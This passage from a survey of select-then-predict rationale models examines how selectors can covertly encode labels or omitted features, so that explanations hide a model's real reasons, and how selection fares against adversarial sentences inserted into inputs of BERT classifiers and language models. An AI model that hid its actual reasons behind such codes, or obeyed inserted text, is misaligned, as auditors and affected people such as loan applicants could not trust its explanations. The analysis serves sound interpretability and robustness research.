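A stricter penalty therefore doesn't help. Doubling λ doubles the code's advantage over the two-word explanation, from λ to 2λ. The lemma doesn't directly cover the penalty with a target length s, because that penalty doesn't always rise with the number of selected words. A target removes the incentive to shrink the rationale to one word, but the selector can still encode the label. There are 455 ways to select three words out of 15, and only two different selections are needed to encode a positive or negative label.

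The selector can also encode the answer when labels are partly random. Jethani and colleagues show that it can use different masks to represent different probabilities. A review of 143 tokens has 10,297 possible selections of at most two tokens, enough to signal the probability of a positive label to several decimal places.

The lemma describes the best solution, which training may not find. But in one experiment on handwritten digits, training came close. L2X, a widely used design that trains both networks together, selected one pixel per image and identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for a model that received the whole image. When Jethani and colleagues gave the same pixels to EVAL-X, a predictor trained separately from that selector, its accuracy was 11.4%, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

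L2X's settings were chosen to give the smallest selection that kept accuracy within 5% of the full model's. If the selector can encode the answer, this rule favors the most efficient code, even though it seems like a sensible way to get concise explanations.

### Evidence that goes missing

A selector can also encode the value of a feature it leaves out. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. If troponin is abnormal, a heart scan is informative, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. If the selector shows the scan for patients with abnormal troponin and the X-ray for the rest, the predictor can infer whether troponin is abnormal from which test it receives. The selector then never has to show the troponin result, although it matters for every patient.

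They tested this on artificial data with 11 random numbers per input. The sign of the eleventh decides which of the others determine the label, so every rationale should include the eleventh. Depending on the version of the data, L2X selected it for 24% to 62% of inputs, and INVASE, another jointly trained design, selected it for 38% to 47%.

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) extends the proof to any feature that matters only through the range it falls in. Two networks that train together can leave out such a feature whenever it falls in its most common range, without losing accuracy. In the artificial data, the eleventh number falls in its most common range half of the time, and INVASE selected it for only about 51% of inputs in the paper's runs. This feature accounted for almost all of the relevant features that INVASE missed. When the researchers put it back by hand, the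 share of relevant features found rose from between 83% and 90% to at least 99.8%.

### REAL-X: a predictor trained on random masks

Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, keeps the predictor from learning the selector's code. During training, a coin toss decides whether to keep each feature, and the predictor learns to predict the label from what is left. With R for the random mask and M for the selector's mask, the two networks minimise different losses:

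- predictor: −log P(Y | R ⊙ X)
- selector: −log P(Y | M ⊙ X) + λ‖M‖

The second loss updates only the selector, so the predictor never adapts to the selector's choices.

Because the coin tosses are unrelated to the label, the pattern of the mask doesn't help the predictor. The predictor's best output is 0.5 for a lone period and, with the frequencies used earlier, 0.86 for "thick lacing". On a positive review, the selector's prediction loss is then 0.69 if it picks the period and 0.15 if it picks the phrase.

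To isolate the effect of the random masks, the researchers also built BASE-X, which is REAL-X with ordinary joint training. These are the accuracies on handwritten digits:

| Method | With its own predictor | With the separate predictor |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The comparison between BASE-X and REAL-X is good evidence that the random masks, and not some other detail of the design, reduce encoding.

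Jethani and colleagues also trained all four methods to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. Two radiologists ranked the selections for 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough to make the diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. With the separate predictor, the accuracy of the three jointly trained methods fell to between 52% and 54% on a set in which about half the hearts were enlarged.

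On the artificial data, REAL-X selected the eleventh number every time, and its accuracy was at most 1.2 percentage points lower than INVASE's. It also selected more irrelevant features, which made up 10.7% of its selections in one version of the data, compared with 1.3% for INVASE. The size of this increase is uncertain because later papers report rates of 15% and 41.9% for REAL-X on data built by the same rule. The run that produced 41.9% used the same penalty weight as the original, so some other part of the training must explain the difference.

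### Are the selector's masks unfamiliar to the predictor?

In theory, the predictor learns the right output for every possible subset of features. With 11 features there are 2,048 subsets, and training can cover them all. Jethani and colleagues checked this by comparing a single model trained on random masks with separate models trained for each subset. The single model came within 0.03 of the separate models on AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

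Text is much harder. If each token in a 143-token beer review has a 50% chance of staying, about 72 tokens remain on average, with a standard deviation of 6. A 29-token rationale, 20% of the review, is seven standard deviations below that average, so training would almost never include one. The predictor would have to extrapolate from half-complete reviews to short phrases, and the selector could exploit its mistakes. Such exploitation may explain the gap between 93.8% and 86.7% in the digit experiment. Both predictors there were trained on random masks, so they should agree if they have learned the right outputs, but the selector had optimised its choices against only one of them.

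A developer could keep fewer tokens at random, since the theory holds for any masks that don't depend on the input and could select any subset of tokens. But the predictor might then memorise the fragments, as Liu and colleagues' predictor mostly did in their random-selection test. REAL-X draws new masks in each round, which makes memorising harder, but nobody has shown that this is enough for short fragments of text.

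Ellinson and colleagues' method, Hide&Seek, trains the selector and predictor together without random masks. It replaces unselected features with values drawn at random from the rest of the data. If these values look real, the predictor can't tell which features the selector chose. On the three artificial datasets with a switch, 3% to 4% of Hide&Seek's selections were irrelevant, compared with 4% to 15% of REAL-X's, and a run took 5 seconds instead of 76. Ellinson and colleagues also built labels from real credit card records, whose features are highly correlated. On the three versions with a switch, Hide&Seek's F1 for finding the relevant features was 71 to 81, compared with 52 to 66 for REAL-X and 57 to 74 for INVASE. INVASE sometimes beat REAL-X on this measure even though it encodes the answer.

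Hide&Seek may transfer badly to text. Its fillers ignore context, so a language model could easily spot a random word in a sentence and infer that the selector left that position out. Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor could do this, though they found no sign of it in their numerical data. Hide&Seek's masks can also take any value between 0 and 1. A feature with a mask value of 0.3 counts as unselected, but 30% of its value still reaches the predictor, so the model does not guarantee that unselected features are excluded.

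### What the selector can still do under REAL-X

REAL-X stops the predictor from decoding the mask, but the selector still reads the whole input and can choose whichever evidence supports the label it has inferred. Suppose a review praises a beer's color and criticizes everything else about its looks, and the selector shows only the praise. If 60% of reviews with that praise are positive, the predictor outputs 0.6 and labels the review positive. The selector could therefore decide the label of every mixed review by choosing which remark to show.

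Training discourages this when stronger evidence is available, because a probability of 0.6 for the correct label still leaves a loss of 0.51. But weak evidence can be enough to recover a label. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) took the label a model had predicted for a film review and picked ten words statistically associated with that label, without consulting the model further. A predictor trained on random masks recovered the label from those words 83.7% of the time. The words may have been genuine evidence in general, but they were chosen to match a prediction the model had already made.

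A developer who wants to mislead could exploit the same weakness. The bank that hides its use of addresses doesn't need its selector to encode the answer, because even a predictor trained on random masks would treat a weak sentence about income as a reason to refuse the loan.

### FRESH: no feedback from the predictor

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, separate the two networks in a different way. They wanted to avoid the unstable training of the 2016 design, but their method, FRESH, also removes the feedback that rewards a code. It has three stages:

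1. A "support" model learns to predict the label from the full text. The developer then scores each word by how much the model attends to it, or by how strongly the output responds to it (its gradient).
2. An extractor keeps the highest-scoring words, or the continuous passage with the highest total score.
3. A new predictor trains from scratch on the extracted text alone.

The extractor never receives a training signal from this predictor, so training can't produce a code shared by the two. Jain and colleagues used BERT for every method and compared how well each predicted the label. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. They measure label prediction, not overlap with human marks. For each method, the table gives the score from the better of two ways of selecting words.

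| Dataset | Text selected | Full text | 2016 design | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| AG News (news topics) | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Movies | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH was also far more stable. Over five random seeds on SST, its score ranged from 0.80 to 0.82, while the 2016 design's ranged from 0.47 to 0.84.

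But FRESH's last stage trains the predictor on the extractor's choices, something REAL-X avoids. If those choices depend on the label in a regular way, the predictor will learn the pattern, even if nothing in training encouraged it. The support model has already predicted a label from the full text, and its scores may reflect that label. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that scores calculated for a particular class, as in SHAP and LIME, can leak that class and make it appear more likely than it is. FRESH would have this problem if its developer scored words by their effect on the predicted class.

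Separate training therefore removes the selector's incentive to encode the answer, but the predictor could still use a code if the selector produced one. This gives no protection against a dishonest developer, because FRESH accepts any scoring rule, including one that produces the comma-and-period code. The final predictor would learn that code in a few steps.

A small human study suggests that accidental codes weren't a large problem in Jain and colleagues' experiments. Annotators guessed the labels of 100 film reviews from FRESH's continuous passages and were right 92% of the time, close to the predictor's score of 0.94. If the predictor had relied on a code, the annotators should have done much worse. The test isn't very sensitive, though, because the passages were 30% of a review, which is over 200 words, and annotators given random passages of that length were still right 84% of the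 time. On MultiRC, they were right 69% of the time with FRESH's passages and 65% with random ones.

The results also vary with the scoring method. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) reports that a FRESH predictor scored 97.1 on Yelp reviews when DeepLift chose the words, compared with 96.9 for a model given the full text. Either the removal of distracting words or information in the choice of words could explain this, but a gap of 0.2 is too small to support either explanation. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH can't explain why it selected a particular rationale.

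### SUWR: choosing without access to the rest

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, restrict the selector itself and define two kinds of leakage. A selector has label leakage if learning which features it selected changes the probability of the label beyond what the selected values already imply. It has feature leakage if learning this changes the probabilities of the unselected values.

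They prove that a selector has neither kind exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the values it includes. If two reviews both contain "thick lacing" in the same place, such a selector is equally likely to select only that phrase in both, whatever else the reviews contain.

Their method, SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), meets this condition by revealing the input in rounds. The selector chooses its first feature before receiving any of the input, so that choice, or the probability distribution it is drawn from, must be the same for every input. The selector then receives that feature's value and either stops or chooses another feature. It can't remove a revealed feature. When it stops, the predictor receives everything revealed.

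The proof that SUWR doesn't leak goes round by round. The first choice doesn't depend on any values. Each later choice, including the choice to stop, depends only on values already revealed, all of which stay in the final rationale. So nothing outside the rationale can have affected the selection.

This holds whatever weights the networks have. The bank from the earlier example couldn't use an applicant's address without including it in the rationale, and an auditor could verify this from the selection procedure alone. Discrimination through correlated features would still be possible, as it is with the Merlin-Arthur classifier.

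### Is revealing in rounds the only way?

Oosterhuis and colleagues conjecture that SUWR covers every selector that doesn't leak, if the data has full support, meaning that any values features can take separately can also occur together. They prove part of the argument but can't show that the rounds always reach each selection often enough.

The conjecture is false, and three features with values of 0 or 1 are enough to refute it. Suppose all eight inputs are equally likely and the selector follows these rules:

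| Inputs | Selected |
|---|---|
| 010 and 011 | first and second |
| 001 and 101 | second and third |
| 100 and 110 | first and third |
| 000 and 111 | all three |

In each of the first three rows, the unselected feature can be 0 or 1, and the selector makes the same choice in both cases, so the selection leaks nothing about the missing value. But no procedure that works in rounds can follow these rules. If it starts with the first feature, that feature will be in the rationale for 001, where it should be absent. Starting with the second fails for 100, and starting with the third fails for 010.

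So a selector can process the whole input and still avoid leakage. This matters for text, where revealing features in rounds is awkward, but nobody has built a practical selector of this kind. Oosterhuis and colleagues do prove the narrower result that, with full support, a selector limited to exactly one feature can avoid leakage only if its choice doesn't depend on the input.

### Which dependence is harmful?

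To test existing methods for leakage, Oosterhuis and colleagues built a problem with ten binary features in five pairs. The label is the square of the number of pairs in which both features are 1. The problem is small enough that they could calculate the best accuracy a selector can reach without leakage at each rationale length. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all exceeded this limit, so all four must leak. SUWR stayed within it.

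Ellinson and colleagues nevertheless list REAL-X as free of leakage. They use "leakage" to mean that the predictor exploits the pattern of the mask, while Oosterhuis and colleagues use it to mean that the selection depends on hidden values, whether or not the predictor exploits this.

Suppose a lender approves a loan only if the applicant passes both an income check and a credit check, and each applicant has an independent 50% chance of passing each one. A selector with access to both results can show one failed check if there is one, and otherwise show both passes. This always justifies the decision and shows 1.25 results on average. SUWR has to start with the same check for everyone, say income, and continue to the credit check only if the applicant passes, so it shows 1.5 results on average.

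The shorter rationales do leak information about the check they leave out. If the selector picks at random when an applicant fails both checks, then showing only a failed income check raises the probability that the applicant passed the credit check from 1/2 to 2/3. But the leak doesn't mislead anyone about the decision, since one failed check is a complete reason for rejection. This is feature leakage without label leakage, although Oosterhuis and colleagues argue that feature leakage implies label leakage whenever features and labels are correlated.

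Their test problem consists of five such pairs. A selector of this kind needs 6.25 features on average to make the label certain, while one without leakage needs at least 7.5. REAL-X could therefore have beaten that limit without using a code. TabNet must have used one, because it predicted the label perfectly from two features, which can't determine the label on their own.

An honest explanation therefore doesn't always require forbidding all dependence on hidden values. Doing so also rules out much of what makes a rationale useful, such as finding and showing the one passage in a long document that settles the matter.

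### How SUWR performed and whether it suits long text

On new examples of the artificial data with a switch, SUWR always selected the eleventh number and predicted better than its rivals. Its AUROC was 0.810, 0.816 and 0.896 on the three versions, compared with 0.748, 0.774 and 0.842 for REAL-X. A predictor given exactly the relevant features scored 0.818, 0.823 and 0.902. On the first version, 20% of the features SUWR selected were irrelevant, compared with 41.9% for REAL-X and 10.2% for INVASE.

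On small images of clothes, SUWR revealed patches of nine pixels at a time. With six patches, it was more accurate than a method that showed the same ten patches of every image, and REAL-X did worse than both. On handwritten digits, SUWR's lead over the fixed selection nearly disappeared when more than 30 pixels were revealed. If a fixed selection works almost as well as choosing pixels for each image, starting the selection without seeing any of the image does little harm.

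Oosterhuis and colleagues didn't test SUWR on text, where having to make the first selection without seeing any of the input is likely to be a bigger problem. The eleventh number always has the same role, and the center of an image usually contains part of the object, but the fortieth word of a review could be about anything. Starting with the first sentence of a beer review would often work for appearance, but the selector would have to search for the text about aroma or palate.

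Because SUWR can't discard what it has revealed, every wrong guess stays in the rationale. If a review has ten sentences of equal length and the evidence is equally likely to be in any of them, the selector will have revealed 5.5 sentences on average by the time it finds the right one. That is 55% of the text, compared with the 18% that people marked for appearance. The selector also has to run once per round, so selecting a fifth of an average film review word by word would take over 150 runs. Revealing whole sentences would take fewer runs but make the rationales even longer.

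## The view that the selector can be trained to ignore inserted text

The safeguards described so far address faults that arise in the model during training. Other researchers focus on text that an attacker adds to the input. If the selector leaves this text out, the predictor never receives it, so in their view selection should itself be a defence, at least against attacks that only add text.

*Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* illustrates this hope with an example in which the researchers added "The tea looks horrible." to a positive beer review. A model that receives the full text switches its label to negative. The select-then-predict model leaves "horrible" out of the rationale and still labels the review positive. The same sentence misled the selector in the example from Zhang, Kong and colleagues, so whether this works depends on what the selector has learned.

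Min, Zhong and colleagues had already tried something similar in *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents* (2018). They put a sentence selector in front of two question-answering networks and tested them on SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer to each question is a phrase from a short passage. In 2017, Jia and Liang had made an adversarial version of SQuAD by adding sentences to the passages that resemble the question but concern something else. For a question about the mayor of San Francisco during Super Bowl 50, the added sentence names the mayor of "Diego Diego" during "Champ Bowl 40".

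One network's F1 on the attacked passages rose from 52.6 to 59.7 when its only input was the selector's top sentence, but the other's rose only from 57.7 to 58.5. Versions that always received the sentence with the answer scored 84.2 and 82.5. Most of the possible benefit was therefore lost because the selector often chose the wrong sentence.

### Adding sentences to five tasks

Chen and colleagues ran a much broader test, on FEVER, MultiRC, SQuAD, beer reviews (for appearance) and hotel reviews (for cleanliness). They trained every model on ordinary text, then added one sentence to the beginning or end of each test input. The sentence was a string of random words, a random sentence from Wikipedia, or an adversarial sentence built to mislead without changing the correct answer. For the FEVER claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", the adversarial sentence was "Jason Bourne was unmarried." For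 reviews, it expressed the opposite sentiment to the true label, but about something irrelevant.

They compared a BERT model that received the full text with two select-then-predict models, VIB and SPECTRA, each of which uses one BERT as the selector and another as the predictor. VIB scores every sentence or word and keeps a fixed share with the highest scores. A training penalty keeps the selection probabilities near that share. SPECTRA calculates the best mask within a fixed budget instead of drawing masks at random.

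Random words and Wikipedia sentences lowered scores by only one or two points, even for the full-text model. The adversarial sentences lowered them far more. Each pair below gives the score without and with the adversarial sentence, averaged over the two positions. The scores are F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the rest.

| Task | Full text | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
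| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

Chen and colleagues conclude from the size of the drops that the select-then-predict models were generally more robust on four of the five tasks. The scores under attack are less favourable to these models. On SQuAD, both lost fewer points than the full-text model but still ended up below it because they started much lower. SPECTRA also ended up below it on FEVER, and on MultiRC the three models finished within a point of one another. Selection gave a clear advantage under attack only on beer reviews and, with VIB, on FEVER.

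The beer result is still impressive. The attack lowered the full-text model's accuracy below the 68.9% it would get by always predicting the more common label, while both select-then-predict models stayed close to 90%.

### How wording and position defeat the selector

On hotel reviews, selection made the attack more effective. To find out why, Chen and colleagues added "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean" to the reviews and counted how often VIB selected the adjective. VIB selected "dirty" or "clean" 98.5% of the time, and "old" or "new" 50% of the time. They also added to beer reviews that the tea was "horrible" or "fabulous", and VIB selected those adjectives 20.5% of the time.

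A selector trained to find evidence about cleanliness will look for "dirty" and "clean", but it has apparently not learned to check whether the word describes the hotel. Once "dirty" is in the rationale, a short selection probably makes a wrong prediction more likely. The predictor receives only about 15% of the review, so it has little else to weigh against that word, while the full-text model receives the whole review.

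The position of the attack sentence mattered as much as its wording. On SQuAD, an attack sentence at the end of the passage lowered VIB's F1 from 77.1 to 72.1, but one at the beginning lowered it to 40.9. Chen and colleagues suggest that the selector learned a bias towards certain positions from the training data. An evaluation that added sentences only at the end, as Jia and Liang's did, would have made VIB look far more robust than it was.

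SQuAD is also a hard case because the researchers set the selector to keep 70% of the sentences in each passage, and passages average only about five sentences. A selector that has to keep so much will often include an added sentence even if it ranks that sentence fairly low.

A correct label doesn't mean that the selector ignored the attack. With the attack at the start of a FEVER document, VIB was still 83.0% accurate, but its rationale contained the attack sentence in 56% of cases. Accuracy varied with what the selector had kept:

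| Rationale contains | Share of documents | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Marked evidence only | 32% | 91.1% |
| Marked evidence and the attack | 34% | 83.3% |
| The attack only | 22% | 73.6% |
| Neither | 12% | 77.7% |

Leaving the attack out of the rationale helps, as the theory predicts. But in the second row, the predictor usually gave the right label despite the attack, and a user who asked why would have seen the attacker's sentence along with the evidence.

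### Training the selector on sentences that don't belong

Chen and colleagues' own remedy, augmented rationale training, adds two random Wikipedia sentences to each training document and penalises the selector for choosing them. On FEVER, this raised VIB's accuracy under attack from 82.6% to 87.0%, almost its accuracy on clean text. When the attack was placed at the start, the share of rationales containing it fell from 56% to 9%. On MultiRC, accuracy under attack rose from 63.6% to 65.5%.

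The training sentences were unrelated to the document, whereas the test sentences imitated the claim. This is the best evidence in these early studies that a selector can learn something more general than the form of one attack. The selector may have learned to notice any sentence that doesn't fit the document, which would help against crude insertions but less against an attacker who writes text that fits.

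Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks*, include one attacked copy of every document in the training data. To make each copy, a program takes the claim or question, replaces names and numbers with similar ones and other words with their opposites, turns the result into a statement and inserts it at a random place in the document. For example, it changes "FC Bayern Munich was founded in 2000" to "DYNAMO Leverkusen Cologne was founded in 1998." Because the program inserts the text, the developer knows exactly which tokens belong to the attack.

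The selector therefore gets a target mask, with 0 for every inserted token and 1 for every other token. The two networks together minimise

L_p + λ₁ · L_m + λ₂ · ‖M‖

where L_p is the prediction loss, L_m is the cross-entropy between the selector's mask and the target mask, and the last term penalises long selections. Ordinary data augmentation also trains on attacked copies, but it gives the network only the correct label and leaves it to work out which words to disregard.

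The table gives scores on attacked text for BERT and RoBERTa, a later and stronger variant of BERT. The last two columns show how much text the trained selector kept.

| Model and dataset | Ordinary training | Data augmentation | Trained selector | Inserted tokens kept | Other tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MultiRC | 62.6 | 61.6 | 66.2 | 1.4% | 98.4% |
| BERT, FEVER | 78.9 | 84.8 | 87.7 | 0.2% | 96.7% |
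| BERT, SQuAD | 62.8 | 80.4 | 83.1 | 27.8% | 99.7% |
| RoBERTa, MultiRC | 76.5 | 82.9 | 85.1 | 6.0% | 96.7% |
| RoBERTa, FEVER | 83.0 | 92.7 | 93.4 | 0.9% | 95.8% |
| RoBERTa, SQuAD | 81.0 | 90.4 | 91.4 | 16.1% | 99.0% |

On MultiRC and FEVER, the selector ignored at least 94% of inserted tokens, and scores were about 8 points higher on average than with ordinary training. With SQuAD included, the average gain was 10.4 points. Most of this gain came from training on attacked examples, since the selector beat data augmentation by only 2.4 points on average. With ten attacked copies of each document, augmentation came within 0.3 points of the selector for BERT on MultiRC and within 0.2 for RoBERTa on FEVER. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues ran each setting once, so differences that small could reverse if the experiments were repeated.

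Selection alone did not help in the one test that isolated it. On SQuAD, a BERT model with a selector but no attack training scored 62.0 under attack, compared with 62.8 for BERT alone. The trained selector's advantage is therefore also unlikely to have come simply from doubling the size of the model.

These rationales are nearly useless as explanations. The selector kept over 95% of the legitimate text in every setting because it was trained to match a target mask that keeps that text. It serves to filter out inserted text before the classifier runs, but a user who asks why the model accepted a claim gets back nearly the whole document.

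### When the training attack resembles the test attack

For MultiRC and FEVER, the same program generated the attacks for training and testing. SQuAD is a harder test because people rewrote the attack sentences used for testing to make them grammatical. The selector let through 16% to 28% of the inserted tokens on SQuAD, compared with 6% or less on the other datasets, though it still scored higher than data augmentation.

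The SQuAD results also show how a network can exploit a familiar attack. BERT with data augmentation scored 93.3 on the program's own attacks, higher than its 86.0 on clean passages. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the fake answer helped the network find the true one, because the program makes the fake by altering the true answer, for example by turning "Dallas Cowboys" into "Michigan Vikings". A network trained on enough of these sentences can look for the phrase that the fake one imitates. BERT's score fell to 80.4 on the human-rewritten attacks. Training on ten times as many attacked examples widened the gap, with scores of 95.9 on the program's attacks and 78.0 on the rewritten ones.

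The trained selector was less prone to this, at 88.3 and 83.1, because it removed most of the sentence that contained the clue. This supports telling the model which words to drop. But Zhang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one known type of attack, and that a developer may not know in advance where hostile text will appear or what form it will take.

### What human-marked rationales added

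In both studies, selectors trained on sentences that people had marked as evidence still let in more of the attack text than one might hope. When Chen and colleagues trained VIB on human annotations, the share of MultiRC rationales that contained the attack sentence rose from 35.8% to 58.7%.

They also report that this model lost more accuracy under attack than the version without human marks, for instance 8.8 points instead of 5.2 on FEVER. Most of that difference arose because the marks had raised scores on clean text, by 2.4 points on FEVER, 3.3 on MultiRC and 9.4 on SQuAD, and the attack removed the gain. Under attack, the model scored 81.4 with the marks and 82.6 without them on FEVER, 63.7 and 63.6 on MultiRC, and 56.5 in both cases on SQuAD. Human marks thus left label accuracy under attack about the same but made it easier for inserted text to get into the rationale.

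Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found the same weakness. Selectors trained only on human marks kept 60% to 92% of inserted tokens but 8% to 18% of the other text. They argue that this happens because people mark the sentences that bear on the claim, and the attack program builds its sentences from the claim. A selector that gets better at finding text that resembles the claim therefore also finds the inserted text more reliably.

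The marks were more useful when combined with attacked examples. Under attack on FEVER, a selector trained on both was within 0.2 points of the accuracy of one trained only to drop hostile tokens. It kept almost none of the attack and less than a quarter of the legitimate text, so the rationale was short enough to serve as an explanation. On MultiRC, accuracy under attack rose from 66.2% to 69.4% with BERT but fell from 85.1% to 82.5% with RoBERTa, whose selector kept 32% of the inserted tokens.

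Shorter rationales can also lose evidence. In one MultiRC story, five friends come to Susan's party and she sends each a thank-you card. The question is whether she sent five cards, and the attack adds "6 thank - you cards did helen send". The selector trained on human marks avoided the attack but left out the number of friends, so the predictor wrongly rejected the answer. With the selector that kept nearly everything else, the predictor was right.

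### AT-BMC: resisting swapped words

Li, Hu and colleagues (2021) approach robustness without relying on the mask in *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction*. Their model, AT-BMC, predicts the label from the whole text, and a second part of the network then marks the words that support this label. AT-BMC is therefore not strictly a select-then-predict model, and it doesn't guarantee that unselected words had no effect.

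Its adversarial training works at two levels. At the word level, a program makes altered copies of the training texts by changing names, places and numbers. It leaves the human-marked rationale untouched, on the assumption that the label will then stay the same. At the embedding level, training shifts the vectors that represent the words by a small amount δ, chosen to do as much harm as possible. The classifier minimises its loss on the shifted input:

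max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of H(Y, P(X + δ))

Here H is the cross-entropy between the true label Y and the output P, and ε limits the size of the shift. Finding the worst δ exactly is impractical, so the method takes two gradient steps towards it. Another term keeps the output probabilities similar before and after the shift.

The boundary constraint trains the network to predict which words begin and end a marked phrase, and to match each beginning with the right end. In "this film is interesting and inspiring", the phrase runs from "interesting" to "inspiring". Removing this constraint lowered agreement with human marks on film reviews from an F1 of 50.6 to 47.4, and removing adversarial training lowered it to 47.7. Li and colleagues conclude that robust models give better rationales, but they measured these scores on clean text.

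The robustness test used three programs that swap words in film reviews until the label flips. None of them inserts a sentence, so the test doesn't measure resistance to the kind of attack that Chen and colleagues studied. The training attacks also substitute words, but the test programs can change any part of the review.

The success rate of PWWS, which replaces important words with synonyms, fell the most, from 96.67% against ordinary BERT to 26.92% against AT-BMC. TextBugger's success rate fell from 90.00% to 26.92%, and TextFooler's from 98.89% to 57.69%.

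These figures imply that AT-BMC labelled only 52 of the 100 test reviews correctly before the attacks, yet the paper gives its accuracy on the full test set as 93.97% and doesn't discuss the discrepancy. The success rate is the share of correctly labelled reviews that the attack turns wrong. BERT labelled 90 reviews correctly before the PWWS attack and 3 after it, so the attack's success rate was 87/90, or 96.67%. AT-BMC labelled 38 correctly after the same attack. A success rate of 26.92% means it started with 52, since 14/52 is 26.92%. The TextFooler result also implies 52.

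Such a low starting point would make the success rate misleading. A model that called every review positive would be right about half the time on balanced data, and no attack could flip its label. AT-BMC kept more labels correct under attack than BERT, 38 against 3, so the training may well have helped, but the reduction of nearly 70 points doesn't reliably show how much.

AT-BMC needs human marks both to learn what to extract and to determine which words the program leaves alone. Their effect on robustness is unclear because no experiment removes them and repeats the attacks. A comparison model by Pruthi and colleagues, which also learned from human marks but without this adversarial training, still switched from a correct label to a wrong one in 95.74% of PWWS attacks, so the marks alone offered little protection.

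Li and colleagues state that they tested whether the classification was robust, not whether the rationale stayed the same. Training that protects the classification may not protect the rationale. When Zhang, Kong and colleagues trained the 2016 design on the altered texts from Li and colleagues' study, its rationales remained about as easy to attack.

### Newer tests on language models

All these experiments used BERT-sized classifiers, but the idea has carried over to large language models. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) recommends a similar method for long documents, in which the model first quotes the relevant passages and a fresh call then receives only those quotations and the question. The paper also advises developers to report separately how often the selection step finds the evidence and how often the final answer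 is right, which addresses the gap between label and rationale in Chen and colleagues' FEVER results.

Irrelevant text still misleads larger models. Hong, Son and colleagues (2026), in *EXCISE*, added one irrelevant sentence to multiple-choice medical questions, and nine open models lost between 19 and 32 points of accuracy. In one case, the added sentence mentioned that the patient's aunt had a parrot with "teardrop-shaped feathers", and the model switched its answer from smudge cells to teardrop cells. When it reasoned in writing, it labelled the parrot a red herring but still used it as a clue.

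Hong and colleagues compared several defences on three open models, two of them from this group of nine. One defence was an instruction to ignore irrelevant text, and another had the model rewrite the case before answering. Their own method, EXCISE, blocks each sentence in turn to find the one whose removal most weakens the model's answer. It keeps that sentence blocked only if the model's internal representation of it fits poorly with the rest of the case. The table gives accuracy in percent.

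| Model | Clean | Sentence added | Told to ignore it | Case rewritten | EXCISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.7 | 40.7 | 40.5 | 55.7 | 57.4 |
| Llama-3-Meerkat-8B | 63.0 | 37.7 | 37.6 | 45.8 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.4 | 33.7 | 33.2 | 36.5 | 56.4 |

Of these methods, rewriting is the most similar to selecting before predicting, and its benefit ranged from less than 3 points to 15. EXCISE was more consistent but lost about 2 points on clean questions. Like Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' selector, EXCISE keeps nearly all the text, so it protects the answer from inserted text but doesn't explain the answer.

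Hong and colleagues also tested added sentences that pointed to the correct option, which the earlier studies had not done. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information between words. Switching off the heads that earlier work had linked to distraction raised accuracy on misleading sentences from 40.8% to 58.8%, but lowered accuracy on helpful sentences from 78.5% to 32.9%. The edited models were avoiding whatever option the added sentence suggested instead of ignoring the sentence, much as BERT with data augmentation had exploited the fake answers in SQuAD. Blocking the added sentence gave similar accuracy whether it was misleading (64.4%) or helpful (65.0%), as expected when a model ignores it.

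*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why removing text is safer than relying on a model to ignore it. Putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" makes the model favor "Berlin" less strongly as the continuation. The attention heads that look for the answer attend little to the unrelated sentence, but it still affects the prediction by other routes. Stopping about ten heads from attending to the added context recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average. A hard mask would block every route to the predictor, provided the selector leaves out the inserted text.

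EXCISE depends on the inserted sentence being noticeably out of place. The sentences added in its main test are designed to fit poorly with the case, since they concern other people or use medical terms in jokes. An attacker could instead write a false but plausible finding about the patient, which would be much harder to distinguish from real evidence.

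## The view that selection alone does not make an explanation trustworthy

The safeguards described so far are meant to improve what the selector picks. Sceptics object that even a sensible selection doesn't show why the model chose the label. The selector is itself a black box, and it may have determined the label before the predictor receives any input.

### A classifier hidden inside the selector

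Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, construct a model to show that selection alone does not make an explanation trustworthy. An ordinary classifier first labels the whole review positive or negative. A selector then picks the first word if the label is positive and the first two words if it is negative, and a predictor learns to recover the label from those words. This select-then-predict model is about as accurate as the original classifier, but its rationales do not explain why a review received its label.

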